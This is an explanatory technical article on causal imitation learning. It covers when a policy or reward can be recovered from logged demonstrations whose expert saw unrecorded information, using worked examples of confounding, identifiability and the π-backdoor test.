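# Recovering a policy or reward from logged demonstrations when the demonstrator has private information

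## What the expert sees, what the log records and what identification means

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone who already acts well. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the goal as approximating the expert's policy, which is a function from the state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. That definition assumes that the expert and the learner observe the same state, but often they don't. For example, a physician may prescribe partly on how frail a patient looks, while the hospital's records contain the prescription, the age and the blood tests but not frailty. A prescribing system trained on those records would lack one of the physician's reasons for the prescription.

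We call the physician the expert, the system the imitator, and the recorded trajectories of states and actions the log. Such logs usually contain no rewards, or scores for how well things went. The expert's private information is anything that influenced the expert's action but is missing from the log. The question is when the imitator can still work out the expert's policy, match the expert's results or infer the expert's goal, and when it would fail even with an unlimited log.

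### A coin only the expert can see

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which it matters that the log omits the expert's reason for acting. In each round, a fair coin U lands on 0 or 1. The player picks an action X, also 0 or 1, and receives the reward Y = X ⊕ U, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match. The expert sees the coin and always plays the opposite number, so it earns 1 in every round. The imitator sees only the logged actions, half of them zeros and half ones. If it copies those frequencies, it chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

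The imitator's policy matches the expert's action frequencies exactly, and no other policy available to the imitator would earn more. Always playing 0, always playing 1 and any mixture of the two all earn 0.5, because nothing the imitator can see is correlated with the coin, and more logged data would not change that.

The coin causes trouble because it affects both the action and the reward. An unrecorded variable that influences both the action and something after it, such as the reward or the next state, is a confounder. If the expert had used the coin only to pick an action, and the reward hadn't depended on it, an imitator that copied the action frequencies would have done just as well on average. Private information can therefore make imitation fail in some problems but not others, and much of the work is determining which.

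Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The learner fits a policy to the logged state-action pairs by minimising the average discrepancy between its actions and the expert's (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). On the coin log, this produces the fifty-fifty policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make the logged behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, then searches for a policy that does well on that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

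The second approach also earns 0.5 on the coin. A player who mixes two actions evenly looks indifferent between them, so the natural inference is that both have the same reward, and planning for that reward does no better. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that both families of methods assume the expert's inputs match those available to the imitator.

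### Causal models and their diagrams

To say where private information does harm, we need to describe how the data were generated, and the standard way is with a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines this as consisting of background variables from outside the model, the variables inside it, a function that determines each inside variable from others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The coin game has one background variable, U, which is equally likely to be either side of the coin. Its inside variables are X and Y, determined by X = ¬U ("not U") and Y = X ⊕ U.

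The imitator never sees such a model. At best it has the causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may appear in the function for the second. The coin's diagram has arrows from U to X, from U to Y and from X to Y. (Many authors leave hidden variables out of the drawing and join X and Y by a two-headed dashed arrow.) An arrow means only that an influence is possible, since the function may not depend on that variable. The diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence.

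From the diagram one can read off which variables must be statistically independent. Take a path between two variables, that is, a chain of arrows followed in either direction without visiting a variable twice. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks the path in either of these cases:

- The set contains a variable on the path that sends out one of the path's arrows. This covers the middle of a chain, A → B → C, and a common cause, A ← B → C.
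- The path has a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet (A → B ← C), and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution compatible with the diagram. If any path stays open, they are dependent given the set in at least one compatible distribution. Suppose X and Y are linked by a common cause Z and by a chain X → W → Y. Conditioning on both Z and W makes X and Y independent, but conditioning on only one of them leaves a path open.

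Colliders often cause confusion because conditioning on one opens a path. In the coin game, if a player who cannot see the coin acts at random, X and U are independent. The reward is a collider on the path X → Y ← U. If we keep only the winning rounds, X is always the opposite of U. The actions in the filtered record are split evenly and every reward is 1, so it has the same distribution as the expert's record. Selecting only successful episodes for a log can therefore make it look as though the demonstrator had private information.

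### Seeing an action and setting it

An intervention, written do(X = x) or do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X. An intervention can also replace the function with a policy. Deploying an imitator does this by replacing the expert's way of choosing with the imitator's, while the coin and the payoff rule stay the same.

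In the coin game the two kinds of probability come apart at once. Suppose, generously, that the log did include rewards. The expert plays 1 only when the coin shows 0, so

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1.

Setting X to 1 from outside tells us nothing about the coin, which remains fair, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(1 ⊕ U = 1) = 0.5.

The same holds for X = 0. The imitator's performance is always 0.5 because it is an average of the do() quantities, weighted by how often the imitator plays each action.

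Logged outcomes can rank the actions in the opposite order from the outcomes of setting each action for everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic in which age U, rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, decides both treatment and recovery. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U ≥ 0.8) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 on treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ on treatment 1, where Δ is a positive number smaller than 0.4. With Δ = 0.1, none of the recorded patients on treatment 0 recover, compared with 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1. But if everybody got treatment 0, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 30 per cent if everybody got treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks useless in the records because physicians gave it only to patients who would not have recovered on either treatment.

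### The Markov property is about independence

Work on sequences of decisions mostly assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state summarises everything in the past that matters for the future. With states S, actions X and rewards Y, the property says that for every step t,

(S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁, X₁,…,Xₜ₋₁, Y₁,…,Yₜ₋₁) ⊥ (Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁,…, Sₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₂,…, Yₜ, Yₜ₊₁,…) | Sₜ

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". One consequence is that the next state's distribution, given the current state and action, does not change when one also learns the earlier history.

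There is no do() anywhere in that formula. It is a claim about conditional independence, and a badly confounded log can satisfy it. Play the coin game over and over with a fresh toss each time: the rounds are independent, so the property holds trivially in the expert's log, and it holds just as well in a record of the imitator's play. One player still earns 1 and the other 0.5. (A coin tossed once and kept for a whole episode is another matter. Earlier actions would then predict later ones, and the property would fail in the log.)

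Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the state matters. A toy store has a stock level, an order and a profit, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden factor, drawn afresh every day, affects the order, the profit and the next day's stock. The Markov property holds both in the manager's log and under any policy that depends only on the stock level. On days with empty stock and no order, the average profit in the log is 0.1, but if someone imposes "no order" on a day with empty stock, the expected profit is 0.82. With future profits discounted by a factor of 0.9 a day, the manager's total comes to 1, while a policy that sets the order equal to the stock level earns 8.2. A planner who trusted the log would have no reason to prefer that policy, because the logged average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock and order.

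Standard methods require the Markov property and also require that no hidden variable influences the action. The second requirement is a causal assumption, and checking that the past is irrelevant given the present does not establish it.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, it can be computed uniquely from the distribution of the log. This distribution is treated as known exactly, as it would be from an infinitely long log, so a failure of identification is never due to too little data. One can prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same log distribution but give different values for the quantity.

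In the coin example, we assume the diagram above and a log that includes rewards. The true model has Y = X ⊕ U. In a rival model, the expert behaves identically but the reward is always 1, whatever the action. The rival also fits the diagram, because an arrow allows influence without requiring it. Both models generate the same log, with an even split of actions and every reward equal to 1. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 in the true model and 1 in the rival, so no calculation on the log could give the right answer for both.

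The definition by Bareinboim and colleagues requires every combination of logged values to have positive probability, but these two models never produce a logged failure. Flipping the reward at random one time in ten in both models fixes this. The logged success rate is then 0.9 in each, while the success rate under do(X = 1) is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

The rival model comes from a general method, which is to treat the frequencies in the log as causal and assume there is no confounding. A model built this way always reproduces the log, so the log alone can never rule out that assumption. For Markov decision processes with hidden confounders, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every model has a counterpart with the same logged transitions and average rewards but different transitions and average rewards under intervention. Ruan and colleagues use a worst case of this kind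 for their impossibility theorem.

To get a positive answer, one has to turn an expression containing do() into one containing only logged frequencies. Do-calculus is a set of three rules for doing so, each licensed by blocked paths in the diagram. The rule that matters most here lets one exchange setting for seeing:

P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w)

whenever W blocks every path between X and Y in the diagram with the arrows out of X deleted. Those deletions leave only the paths that enter X from behind, the "backdoor" paths, along which X and Y can be associated without X having any effect. The other two rules let one add or drop an irrelevant observation, and add or drop an action that has no effect. In a Markov decision process where nothing hidden reaches the action, the current state blocks all the backdoor paths, and the rule justifies reading transition probabilities straight off the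 log. In the coin game the path X ← U → Y stays open and the rule does not apply.

Recording the coin would block that path and permit the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u).

Even so, the expert never plays the number that matches the coin, so the log has no rows from which to estimate half of those terms. The imitator could copy the expert's rule but could not estimate from the data how much reward it would lose by breaking that rule.

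A hidden confounder does not always prevent identification. If X affects Y only through a recorded variable W, and the confounder of X and Y has no arrow into W, the rules lead to what Pearl named the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′).

Every term on the right comes from the log. If repeated use of the do-calculus rules cannot remove the do(), the quantity is not identifiable from the diagram. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) cites two 2006 proofs of this result, one by Shpitser and Pearl and the other by Huang and Valtorta.

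Quantities that are not identifiable from the diagram alone can become identifiable under further assumptions, for instance about the form of the functions or the noise, because these rule out some rival models. The results can be wrong if the assumptions are. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) presents a method that recovers an expert's policy in the presence of hidden confounders. Its discussion of limitations describes the explicit assumptions as essential to identifiability but not valid in every application.

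Imitation is harder still because real logs normally omit the rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that when the reward is unrecorded, a policy's expected reward is not identifiable from the diagram, whether or not there is a confounder. The imitator therefore cannot calculate how well it will do. It may still do as well as the expert if the expert's performance is imitable, meaning that one policy computable from the log matches that performance in every model that fits the assumptions.

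## Deciding what has to be recovered

Learning from an expert can mean several things, and a log that suffices for one of them may be useless for another. In what follows, S is the recorded state, U is the expert's private information, X is the action and Y is the reward. The history H is everything recorded up to the present step, including past actions. The table lists five possible targets, using the example of the physician whose records omit frailty.

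| Target | For the physician | What it takes besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy given S and U | How prescriptions depend on blood tests and frailty together | A way to recover U, or strong assumptions about it |
| Average behaviour given S | How often patients with these blood tests get the drug | Nothing |
| Best prediction of the action given H | How likely this patient is to get the drug, given earlier visits | Nothing, unless noise that the expert did not see also affected the logged actions |
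| A policy that matches the expert's performance | Any prescribing rule under which patients do as well | A causal diagram that permits it |
| Reward | What the physician was trying to achieve | Assumptions about how the expert chose and which rewards are possible |

### Why the full policy is out of reach

The average behaviour P(x | s), which one can read straight off the log, blends the full policy π_E over the private information:

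P(x | s) = Σᵤ π_E(x | s, u) P(u | s).

Both factors on the right are unknown, and many combinations of them give the same left-hand side. Suppose one expert copies a hidden fair coin, while another ignores the coin and picks 0 or 1 at random. Both leave a log that is half zeros and half ones, but when the coin shows 1, the copier plays 1 with probability 1 and the other expert with probability 0.5. The full policy is therefore not identifiable from the log. If matching the coin gives a reward of 1, the copier's expected reward is also twice the other expert's, and the log doesn't show this difference either.

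*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* makes the same point about sequences of decisions. Its method recovers a policy equal to the expert's expected action given the history, but the expert's private variables remain unidentified even under the paper's assumptions.

The problem may remain even if the imitator can see U once it is deployed. For example, a hospital could start recording frailty, but its old records would still lack it. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this case in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. The private information is a context that stays fixed for a whole episode and can affect both rewards and transitions. An optimal expert sees the context, the log omits it, and the imitator sees it when acting. The imitator may also practise in the environment, but it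 receives no rewards.

Their impossibility proof pairs different policies with different context distributions so that they produce the same log. Suppose a one-step problem has contexts 0, 1 and 2, and the log contains actions 0, 1 and 2 in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of episodes respectively. One expert who would produce this log always plays the context's own number, and meets contexts 0, 1 and 2 in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of episodes. Another always plays the next number up (or 0 in context 2), and meets the contexts in 30, 20 and 50 per cent of episodes.

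Either expert could be optimal, since the reward might be 1 for the action with the context's number or for the action with the next number up. An imitator that copies the wrong expert gets a reward of 0 in every episode, even though it can see the context. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of experts exists whenever there are at least as many contexts as actions, the context does not affect transitions, and the frequency of each context in the log is unknown.

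Knowing how often each context occurs sometimes helps. Suppose the log and deployment have the same mix of two contexts, and the expert goes left in one and right in the other. If the "left" context occurs 70 per cent of the time, then 70 per cent of logged moves go left, whereas the reverse policy would go left only 30 per cent of the time. If each context occurs half the time, both policies go left half the time, and the log can't be used to distinguish them.

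Tennenholtz and colleagues define the "ambiguity set" as all the deterministic policies (those that never randomise) that fit the logged frequencies of states and actions. Without information about rewards, one cannot rule out any member of the set, because each is optimal for a reward that gives 1 for agreeing with it. An imitator can hedge by drawing a policy from the set at random at the start of each episode, which in the fifty-fifty case earns half the expert's reward. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because going left 70 per cent of the time in both contexts would also fit the 70–30 log.

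The problem is easier when the context changes how the environment responds but not the reward. Expected reward then depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs, so any policy that reproduces the logged frequencies earns what the expert earned in the log. But such a policy may not be optimal at deployment if the mix of contexts has shifted, even if every deployment context could have appeared in the log. Tennenholtz and colleagues state a theorem that it always is, but there are counterexamples. Suppose half of the logged episodes were unwinnable and every deployment episode is winnable. An imitator that loses half of the deployment episodes can reproduce the logged frequencies exactly, yet it earns half of what it could have.

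Their experiments fit the broader pattern. In a grid world, they omitted the wall layout from the log and shifted only that layout, which affects movement but not reward. The imitator did about as well as it did without a shift. In a simulated recommender system, 20 hidden user features affected what users wanted. An imitator trained on 100 expert trajectories reached the optimal score when users came from the same population as in the log, but its score fell as the population shifted. With a mirror-image population, it learned a catastrophic policy that still looked optimal by its own training measure.

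A limit on the shift between log and deployment helps only if it is tight. If the odds of each context change by at most a factor of Γ, the expert's policy reproduces the logged frequencies to within Γ − 1. Once Γ reaches 2, this bound rules out nothing, because two frequencies can't differ by more than 1.

### Average behaviour and predictions from history

An imitator that does not recover U can still recover P(x | s). Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that cloning does this if the policy class is flexible enough, because minimising the usual loss then yields the expert's policy averaged over everything the imitator cannot see.

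That average can be a very poor policy. In the Poisoned Doors example with four doors, one door needs a code and gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code; one gives 2 and the other two give −2, and the good door changes at random between episodes. The expert knows which door is good and goes straight to it. The clone picks one of the three at random and gets (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 on average. It would do better to learn the code by trial and error, but the expert never enters the code, so the log doesn't contain it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) treats this as a general problem, because an imitator that sees less than the expert may need to explore, and an expert who already knows the answer never demonstrates exploration. It addresses the problem with a prior over the penalty for exploring.

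Averaging over what only the expert sees loses nothing if the expert's action is independent of it, given what the imitator sees. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that this condition is sufficient for exact imitation. Their method meets it by having the expert act on a learned representation of the information that both sides share, which requires an expert that is still being trained and so doesn't help with an existing log.

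The history can narrow the gap. For a numerical action, the prediction with the least squared error is

E[π_E(Sₜ, Uₜ) | Hₜ],

where π_E now stands for the action the expert intends. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, an airline's pricing experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the log omits. Earlier prices may carry information about them.

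How much the history helps depends on whether the private information lasts. If the expert sees a fresh coin toss each round, earlier rounds don't help the imitator guess the next one. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies information that stays fixed for an episode. In one of its problems, one of five levers is correct throughout the episode, and each pull produces noisy feedback. The imitator has to guess at first but can eventually find the right lever, so over a long episode it can match the expert's average reward even though its early actions differed. But the best prediction on the log applies to histories that the expert produced, and it can mislead an imitator whose history consists of its own guesses.

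### Imitability and identifiability come apart

Often nobody needs the expert's rule, as long as the imitator does equally well. Let G be the causal diagram, Π the set of policies open to the imitator, and P(o) the distribution of the recorded variables. Zhang and colleagues define the expert's reward distribution P(y) as imitable with respect to G and Π if some policy π in Π, uniquely computable from P(o), satisfies

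P(y | do(π); M) = P(y; M) for every model M compatible with G.

The policy may depend on the log, but for any given log it has to work in every model that fits both the log and the diagram, because the imitator can't tell which of those models is true. Bareinboim and colleagues use a looser target, requiring only that the imitator's average reward be at least as high as the expert's.

The definition does not require the imitator to know how much reward it will get. The imitator could not meet such a requirement, because no policy's value is identifiable when the reward is unrecorded.

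Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the chain X → W → Y, where the log contains X and W and there is no confounder. For any policy π(x),

P(y | do(π)) = Σₓ Σ_w P(y | w) P(w | x) π(x).

Setting π(x) = P(x) turns the right-hand side into P(y), so copying the expert's action frequencies is guaranteed to match the expert's reward distribution. The expected reward itself stays unknown because the log does not determine P(y | w). Suppose W always equals X and the expert plays 1 in 80 per cent of rounds. The expert and the copy both earn 0.8 on average if Y = W, and 0.2 if Y = ¬W. Always playing 1 would earn 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the log is the same in both.

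In Zhang and colleagues' model with a hidden confounder U of X and Y, U is a fair coin, X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ ¬W, so the reward Y is 1 exactly when W equals U. As in the coin game, the expert earns 1 in every round and every policy open to the imitator earns 0.5 on average, so the expert's performance is not imitable.

Yet if someone recorded Y, the effect of X on Y would be identifiable from this diagram by the front-door formula. Applying the formula to data requires that W sometimes differ from X, so let it differ at random in one round in ten. The expert then earns 0.9. In the log, P(Y = 1 | w, x′) is 1 if w = x′ and 0 otherwise, and x′ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For either action x, the formula gives

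P(Y = 1 | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) × 0.5 = 0.5.

With rewards recorded, one could therefore calculate exactly how far every imitator will fall short, and still be unable to do anything about it.

Even when the diagram gives no guarantee, a particular log may still allow success. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance "practically imitable" if a single policy matches it in every model that fits both the diagram and the log's distribution. They keep the confounded chain but change the functions to X = U_X ⊕ U_Y, W = X ⊕ U_W and Y = W ⊕ U_Y. The hidden variables are independent. U_X and U_Y each equal 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W equals 1 with probability 0.1. The expert earns 0.82 on average. If the log includes W and Y, the front-door formula shows that always playing 0 also earns 0.82. Copying the expert's action frequencies, which means playing 0 in 82 per cent of rounds, earns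 only about 0.70.

### Choosing a target

For a system that will act, matching the expert's performance is usually the sensible target. It doesn't require recorded rewards, and for a single decision the π-backdoor test determines from the causal diagram whether it is possible. The drawbacks are that one has to defend the diagram and that the system will be mediocre if the expert is.

Average behaviour is the right target for forecasting. A hospital planning its drug stocks needs to know how many patients will get the drug, and the physician's reasons don't matter as long as the patient population stays the same. If more patients become frail, P(u | s) changes, and the old average will be wrong even though the physician's rule hasn't changed.

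That and auditing whether the physician responded to frailty at all are the main reasons to want the full policy. Anyone who needs the full policy should try to get U recorded, since even a small sample that includes U contains information that no number of extra rows without it would supply.

Predicting from the history makes most sense when the private information lasts and early mistakes do little harm. Swamy and colleagues' guarantees require that the imitator can recover from its first errors, so they don't apply where one wrong prescription does permanent harm.

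The reward is worth recovering if the imitator has to work in a changed environment or do better than the expert. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a driver who plays 1 in 90 per cent of rounds and earns an unknown amount α each time they do. Copying the driver earns an average of 0.9α per round, the same as the driver, whatever α is. An imitator who also knew that α is positive would always play 1 and earn α per round, but that knowledge has to come from outside the log.

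An imitator that can receive rewards while it practises need not learn everything from the log. Weihs and colleagues have it imitate the expert where its own observations are enough to predict the expert's action, and learn from rewards elsewhere. Tennenholtz and colleagues also use rewards, and their method converges to an optimal policy under any shift in the contexts, provided the log covers all the contexts met at deployment.

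## Testing whether a single decision can be imitated

For one decision X and one unrecorded reward Y, the causal diagram determines whether an imitator is guaranteed to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues test this by checking which paths connect X and Y in the diagram. The test uses no data, and the log is needed only afterwards, to estimate the policy.

### The π-backdoor test

The procedure has four steps:

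1. Draw the causal diagram, including the hidden variables and the reward.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves X, so that only the backdoor paths between X and Y remain.
3. List the recorded variables that the imitator will also see when it acts, leaving out anything that the action affects.
4. Look for a set Z of these variables that blocks every remaining path between X and Y.

A set that does this is a π-backdoor set, and it may be empty. The theorem is that, as long as the action can affect the reward, the expert's reward distribution is imitable if and only if a π-backdoor set exists. The imitator then looks at the values z and picks each action x with probability P(x | z), which is how often the expert picked x in logged cases with those values. (If the action can't affect the reward, every policy matches the expert.)

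Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that it is enough to test one set, made up of every usable variable from which a chain of arrows leads to X or to Y. If this set leaves a path open, so does every other set, so there is no need to search all the subsets, of which twenty usable variables have more than a million. If the set passes, a smaller one may pass too and is usually better in practice, because the expert's frequencies are easier to estimate with fewer combinations of values.

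Ordinary behavioural cloning is valid in one special case of the theorem, where the expert's inputs form a π-backdoor set. This holds if the imitator sees every input the expert used and no other cause of the action also affects another variable in the diagram.

The right inputs for the imitator need not be the expert's, though. Suppose a driver slows down on hearing rain on the roof. The log has no sound, but it does show whether the road is wet, and the rain affects safety only by making the road wet. The backdoor path runs from the driver's speed to the rain, then to the wet road, then to safety. Conditioning on whether the road is wet blocks this path, so an imitator should use that information even if the driver didn't.

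To see why a π-backdoor set is sufficient, write the expert's reward distribution as

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z),

where both sums run over x and z. The first equality is ordinary probability. The second is the do-calculus rule for exchanging seeing and setting, which applies because Z blocks the backdoor paths. If an imitator follows a policy π(x | z), the reward distribution becomes

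P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z).

The term P(z) stays the same because the action doesn't affect Z. Setting π(x | z) = P(x | z) therefore makes the two distributions equal. This works even though the imitator never learns P(y | do(x), z), because the same term appears in both sums.

### The missing tail light

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with drone footage of a highway. The footage shows a driver's acceleration X and the speeds and positions Z of that driver's car and the car in front. It does not show the front car's tail light L, which the driver can see. The reward depends on X, Z and L.

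In their binary version, Z and a hidden variable U are independent fair coins, and

L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ ¬L, Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L.

Substituting X into the last equation gives Y = Z ⊕ ¬L ⊕ Z ⊕ L = ¬L ⊕ L = 1, so the expert always earns 1.

Substituting L into the equation for X gives X = Z ⊕ ¬(Z ⊕ U) = ¬U. Because U is independent of Z, the driver chooses 1 in half of the logged cases for each value of Z. The cloner therefore chooses 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. Its reward is X ⊕ Z ⊕ L = X ⊕ U, which averages 0.5 because its X is independent of U. Any other rule based on Z would also average 0.5.

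The diagram contains the path X ← L → Y, and no recorded variable lies on it. No π-backdoor set exists, so the test correctly shows that successful imitation is not guaranteed.

If the arrow from L to Y is removed, the tail light still influences the driver but no longer affects the reward. Two backdoor paths remain, X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y, and Z blocks both. Copying P(x | z) is now correct, even though the cloner still can't see the light and tosses a coin where the driver responded to it, because X and Z have the same joint distribution whoever is driving, and the reward depends only on X, Z and independent noise. For example, if the reward is 1 when X and Z are both 1, the driver and the cloner each earn 0.25 on average.

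### Why no policy is safe when the test fails

The other half of the theorem says that if no π-backdoor set exists, some model that fits the diagram defeats every policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this by building such a model. A small instance has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and a recorded variable W that the imitator sees before acting. The arrows give

X ← U₁ → W ← U₂ → Y,

and there are also arrows from W to Y and from X to Y. If the imitator ignores W, the path X ← U₁ → W → Y stays open. If it uses W, which is a collider, it opens the path X ← U₁ → W ← U₂ → Y. Neither choice passes the test.

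The adversarial model sets X = U₁, W = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and Y = ¬(X ⊕ W ⊕ U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips. When the expert acts, each flip enters the formula for Y twice and cancels, so the reward is always 1. When the imitator chooses X, the reward becomes ¬(X ⊕ U₁), so the imitator has to guess U₁. W carries no information about U₁ on its own, so every imitator policy has an expected reward of 0.5.

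The general proof works in the same way. If the test fails, and every variable the imitator can't use is treated as hidden, there is an open path from X to Y on which every recorded variable is a collider. The proof makes each hidden cause on that path a fair coin flip, and each other variable the exclusive or of the variables with arrows into it. Every coin reaches the reward by two routes, so it cancels out. When the imitator takes over the action, it cuts one of these routes. One coin then no longer cancels, and the imitator can't infer its value from what it sees.

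The test checks for a worst-case guarantee and doesn't measure how much reward is lost, so a cloner may still do well in practice when the test fails. Suppose the tail light matters to a 0-or-1 reward in only one case in a hundred. The test still fails, but copying P(x | z) can lower the average reward by at most 0.01.

### Recorded variables that do harm

An extra input can turn a correct imitator into an incorrect one, because conditioning on a collider opens a path. Giving the imitator every recorded variable and letting the learning algorithm choose among them can therefore fail.

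Zhang and colleagues show this with a second version of the highway. The tail light now has no direct effect on the reward, and the footage also records W, whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car responds to the tail light and to the weather, which the log omits and which also affects the reward. This creates the path

X ← L → W ← weather → Y.

The path stays blocked as long as the imitator ignores W, so Z alone is a π-backdoor set, but Z and W together are not.

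A separate imitator was trained on each set of inputs. Its error was the L1 distance between its reward distribution and the expert's, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The imitator that used only Z had an error of 0.0018. The one that used both Z and W had an error of 0.2937, although it had strictly more information.

A simpler version, with no Z, shows where the loss comes from. The tail light L and the weather U are independent, and each is 1 with probability of about 0.62. W is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The expert sets X = L, and the reward is 1 if X differs from U and 0 otherwise. The expert earns 0.472 on average. An imitator that ignores W and sets X to 1 with the same probability as the expert also earns 0.472, but one that copies P(x | w) earns only 0.292.

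When W = 0, L and U can't both be 1, so they tend to differ, and the expert wins 76 per cent of the time. The imitator that copies P(x | w) plays 1 as often as the expert does, but its choices are unrelated to U, and it wins only 47 per cent of the time. When W = 1, both the expert and this imitator always play 1 and always lose. The imitator that ignores W also wins less often than the expert when W = 0, but when W = 1 it sometimes plays 0 and wins, which exactly makes up the difference.

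Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to find probabilities for which using W greatly harms the imitator's performance, and they built the larger experiment on the result. The car speeds were real, but the tail light, the weather and the reward were constructed. The typical harm may be much smaller. When Bareinboim and colleagues drew 10,000 random models from a two-decision diagram with a harmful variable, cloning with every recorded variable missed the expert's performance by 0.13 per cent on average, while cloning with the correct inputs missed it by 0.04 per cent.

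The harm can be much worse if conditions change after training. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot crossing a maze in a hidden wind. The imitator could not see which way the robot was facing, but it had a compass that the wind disturbed. In a medium-sized maze, the expert reached the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs, a cloner that left out the compass in 77.9 per cent, and a cloner that used all its sensors in none.

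That test took place after the distribution of the wind had changed. For three other learning methods, Tagor and colleagues also tracked performance under the original wind, and there the versions with and without the compass did about equally well. In some cases the compass even helped. A developer who tested only under the original conditions would have had no reason to remove it. (The π-backdoor theorem doesn't cover this experiment exactly, because it assumes that the environment stays the same, and because the robot's hidden orientation already rules out a perfect match.)

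### When the diagram gives no guarantee but the log helps

The π-backdoor test requires a policy that works whatever the probabilities in the log are. Practical imitability is a weaker condition because it requires the policy to work only in models that also reproduce the log.

This is hard to establish when the reward is unrecorded, so Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable to use in its place. Suppose a drug affects a patient's long-term health only through blood pressure, and the log includes later blood pressure readings but not long-term health. If nothing else connects the choice of drug with health, an imitator that produces the same distribution of blood pressure as the physician must also produce the same distribution of health.

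A set S of recorded variables with this property is a surrogate. To check for one, add a new variable to the diagram with a single arrow into X, representing a change in how the action gets chosen. Also add arrows into X from whatever the new policy uses as input. S is a surrogate if it blocks every path from the new variable to Y. Then, for every policy π under consideration,

P(y | do(π)) = Σₛ P(y | s) P(s | do(π)).

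The log doesn't determine P(y | s), but again this doesn't matter. If P(s | do(π)) = P(s), the reward distribution is the expert's.

The imitator also has to predict how its policy would affect S. Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate paired with a class of policies whose effect on S is identifiable an "imitation instrument". It is unrelated to an instrumental variable, which is a recorded source of variation independent of the hidden noise. The class of policies matters because using a particular input can make the effect unidentifiable. In one of their diagrams, the effect on S is identifiable only if the policy does not use a certain collider.

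Take the confounded chain in which always playing 0 matched the expert, and put a recorded S where the reward was. Let the unrecorded reward Y depend only on S. The equations are

X = U_X ⊕ U_Y, W = X ⊕ U_W, S = W ⊕ U_Y,

where U_X and U_Y each equal 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W equals 1 with probability 0.1. The hidden U_Y affects both X and S, so the π-backdoor test fails.

When the expert acts, U_Y cancels and S = U_X ⊕ U_W. The log therefore has P(S = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The front-door formula predicts the effect of an intervention. Its inner sum, the average of P(S = 1 | w, x′) over the logged actions x′, is 0.9 for w = 0 and 0.1 for w = 1. W equals X nine times in ten, so

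P(S = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,
P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Always playing 0 gives S the same distribution as in the log, and so gives Y the same distribution too.

With binary variables and a policy that has no inputs, there is a general solution. The imitator should play 1 with probability

π(X = 1) = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))].

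Here the numerator is 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. If U_X equals 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, then P(S = 1) falls to 0.66 while the two interventional probabilities stay the same. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.82)/(0.18 − 0.82) = 0.25, so the imitator should play 1 a quarter of the time. Copying the expert's action frequencies would produce S = 1 only about 60 per cent of the time.

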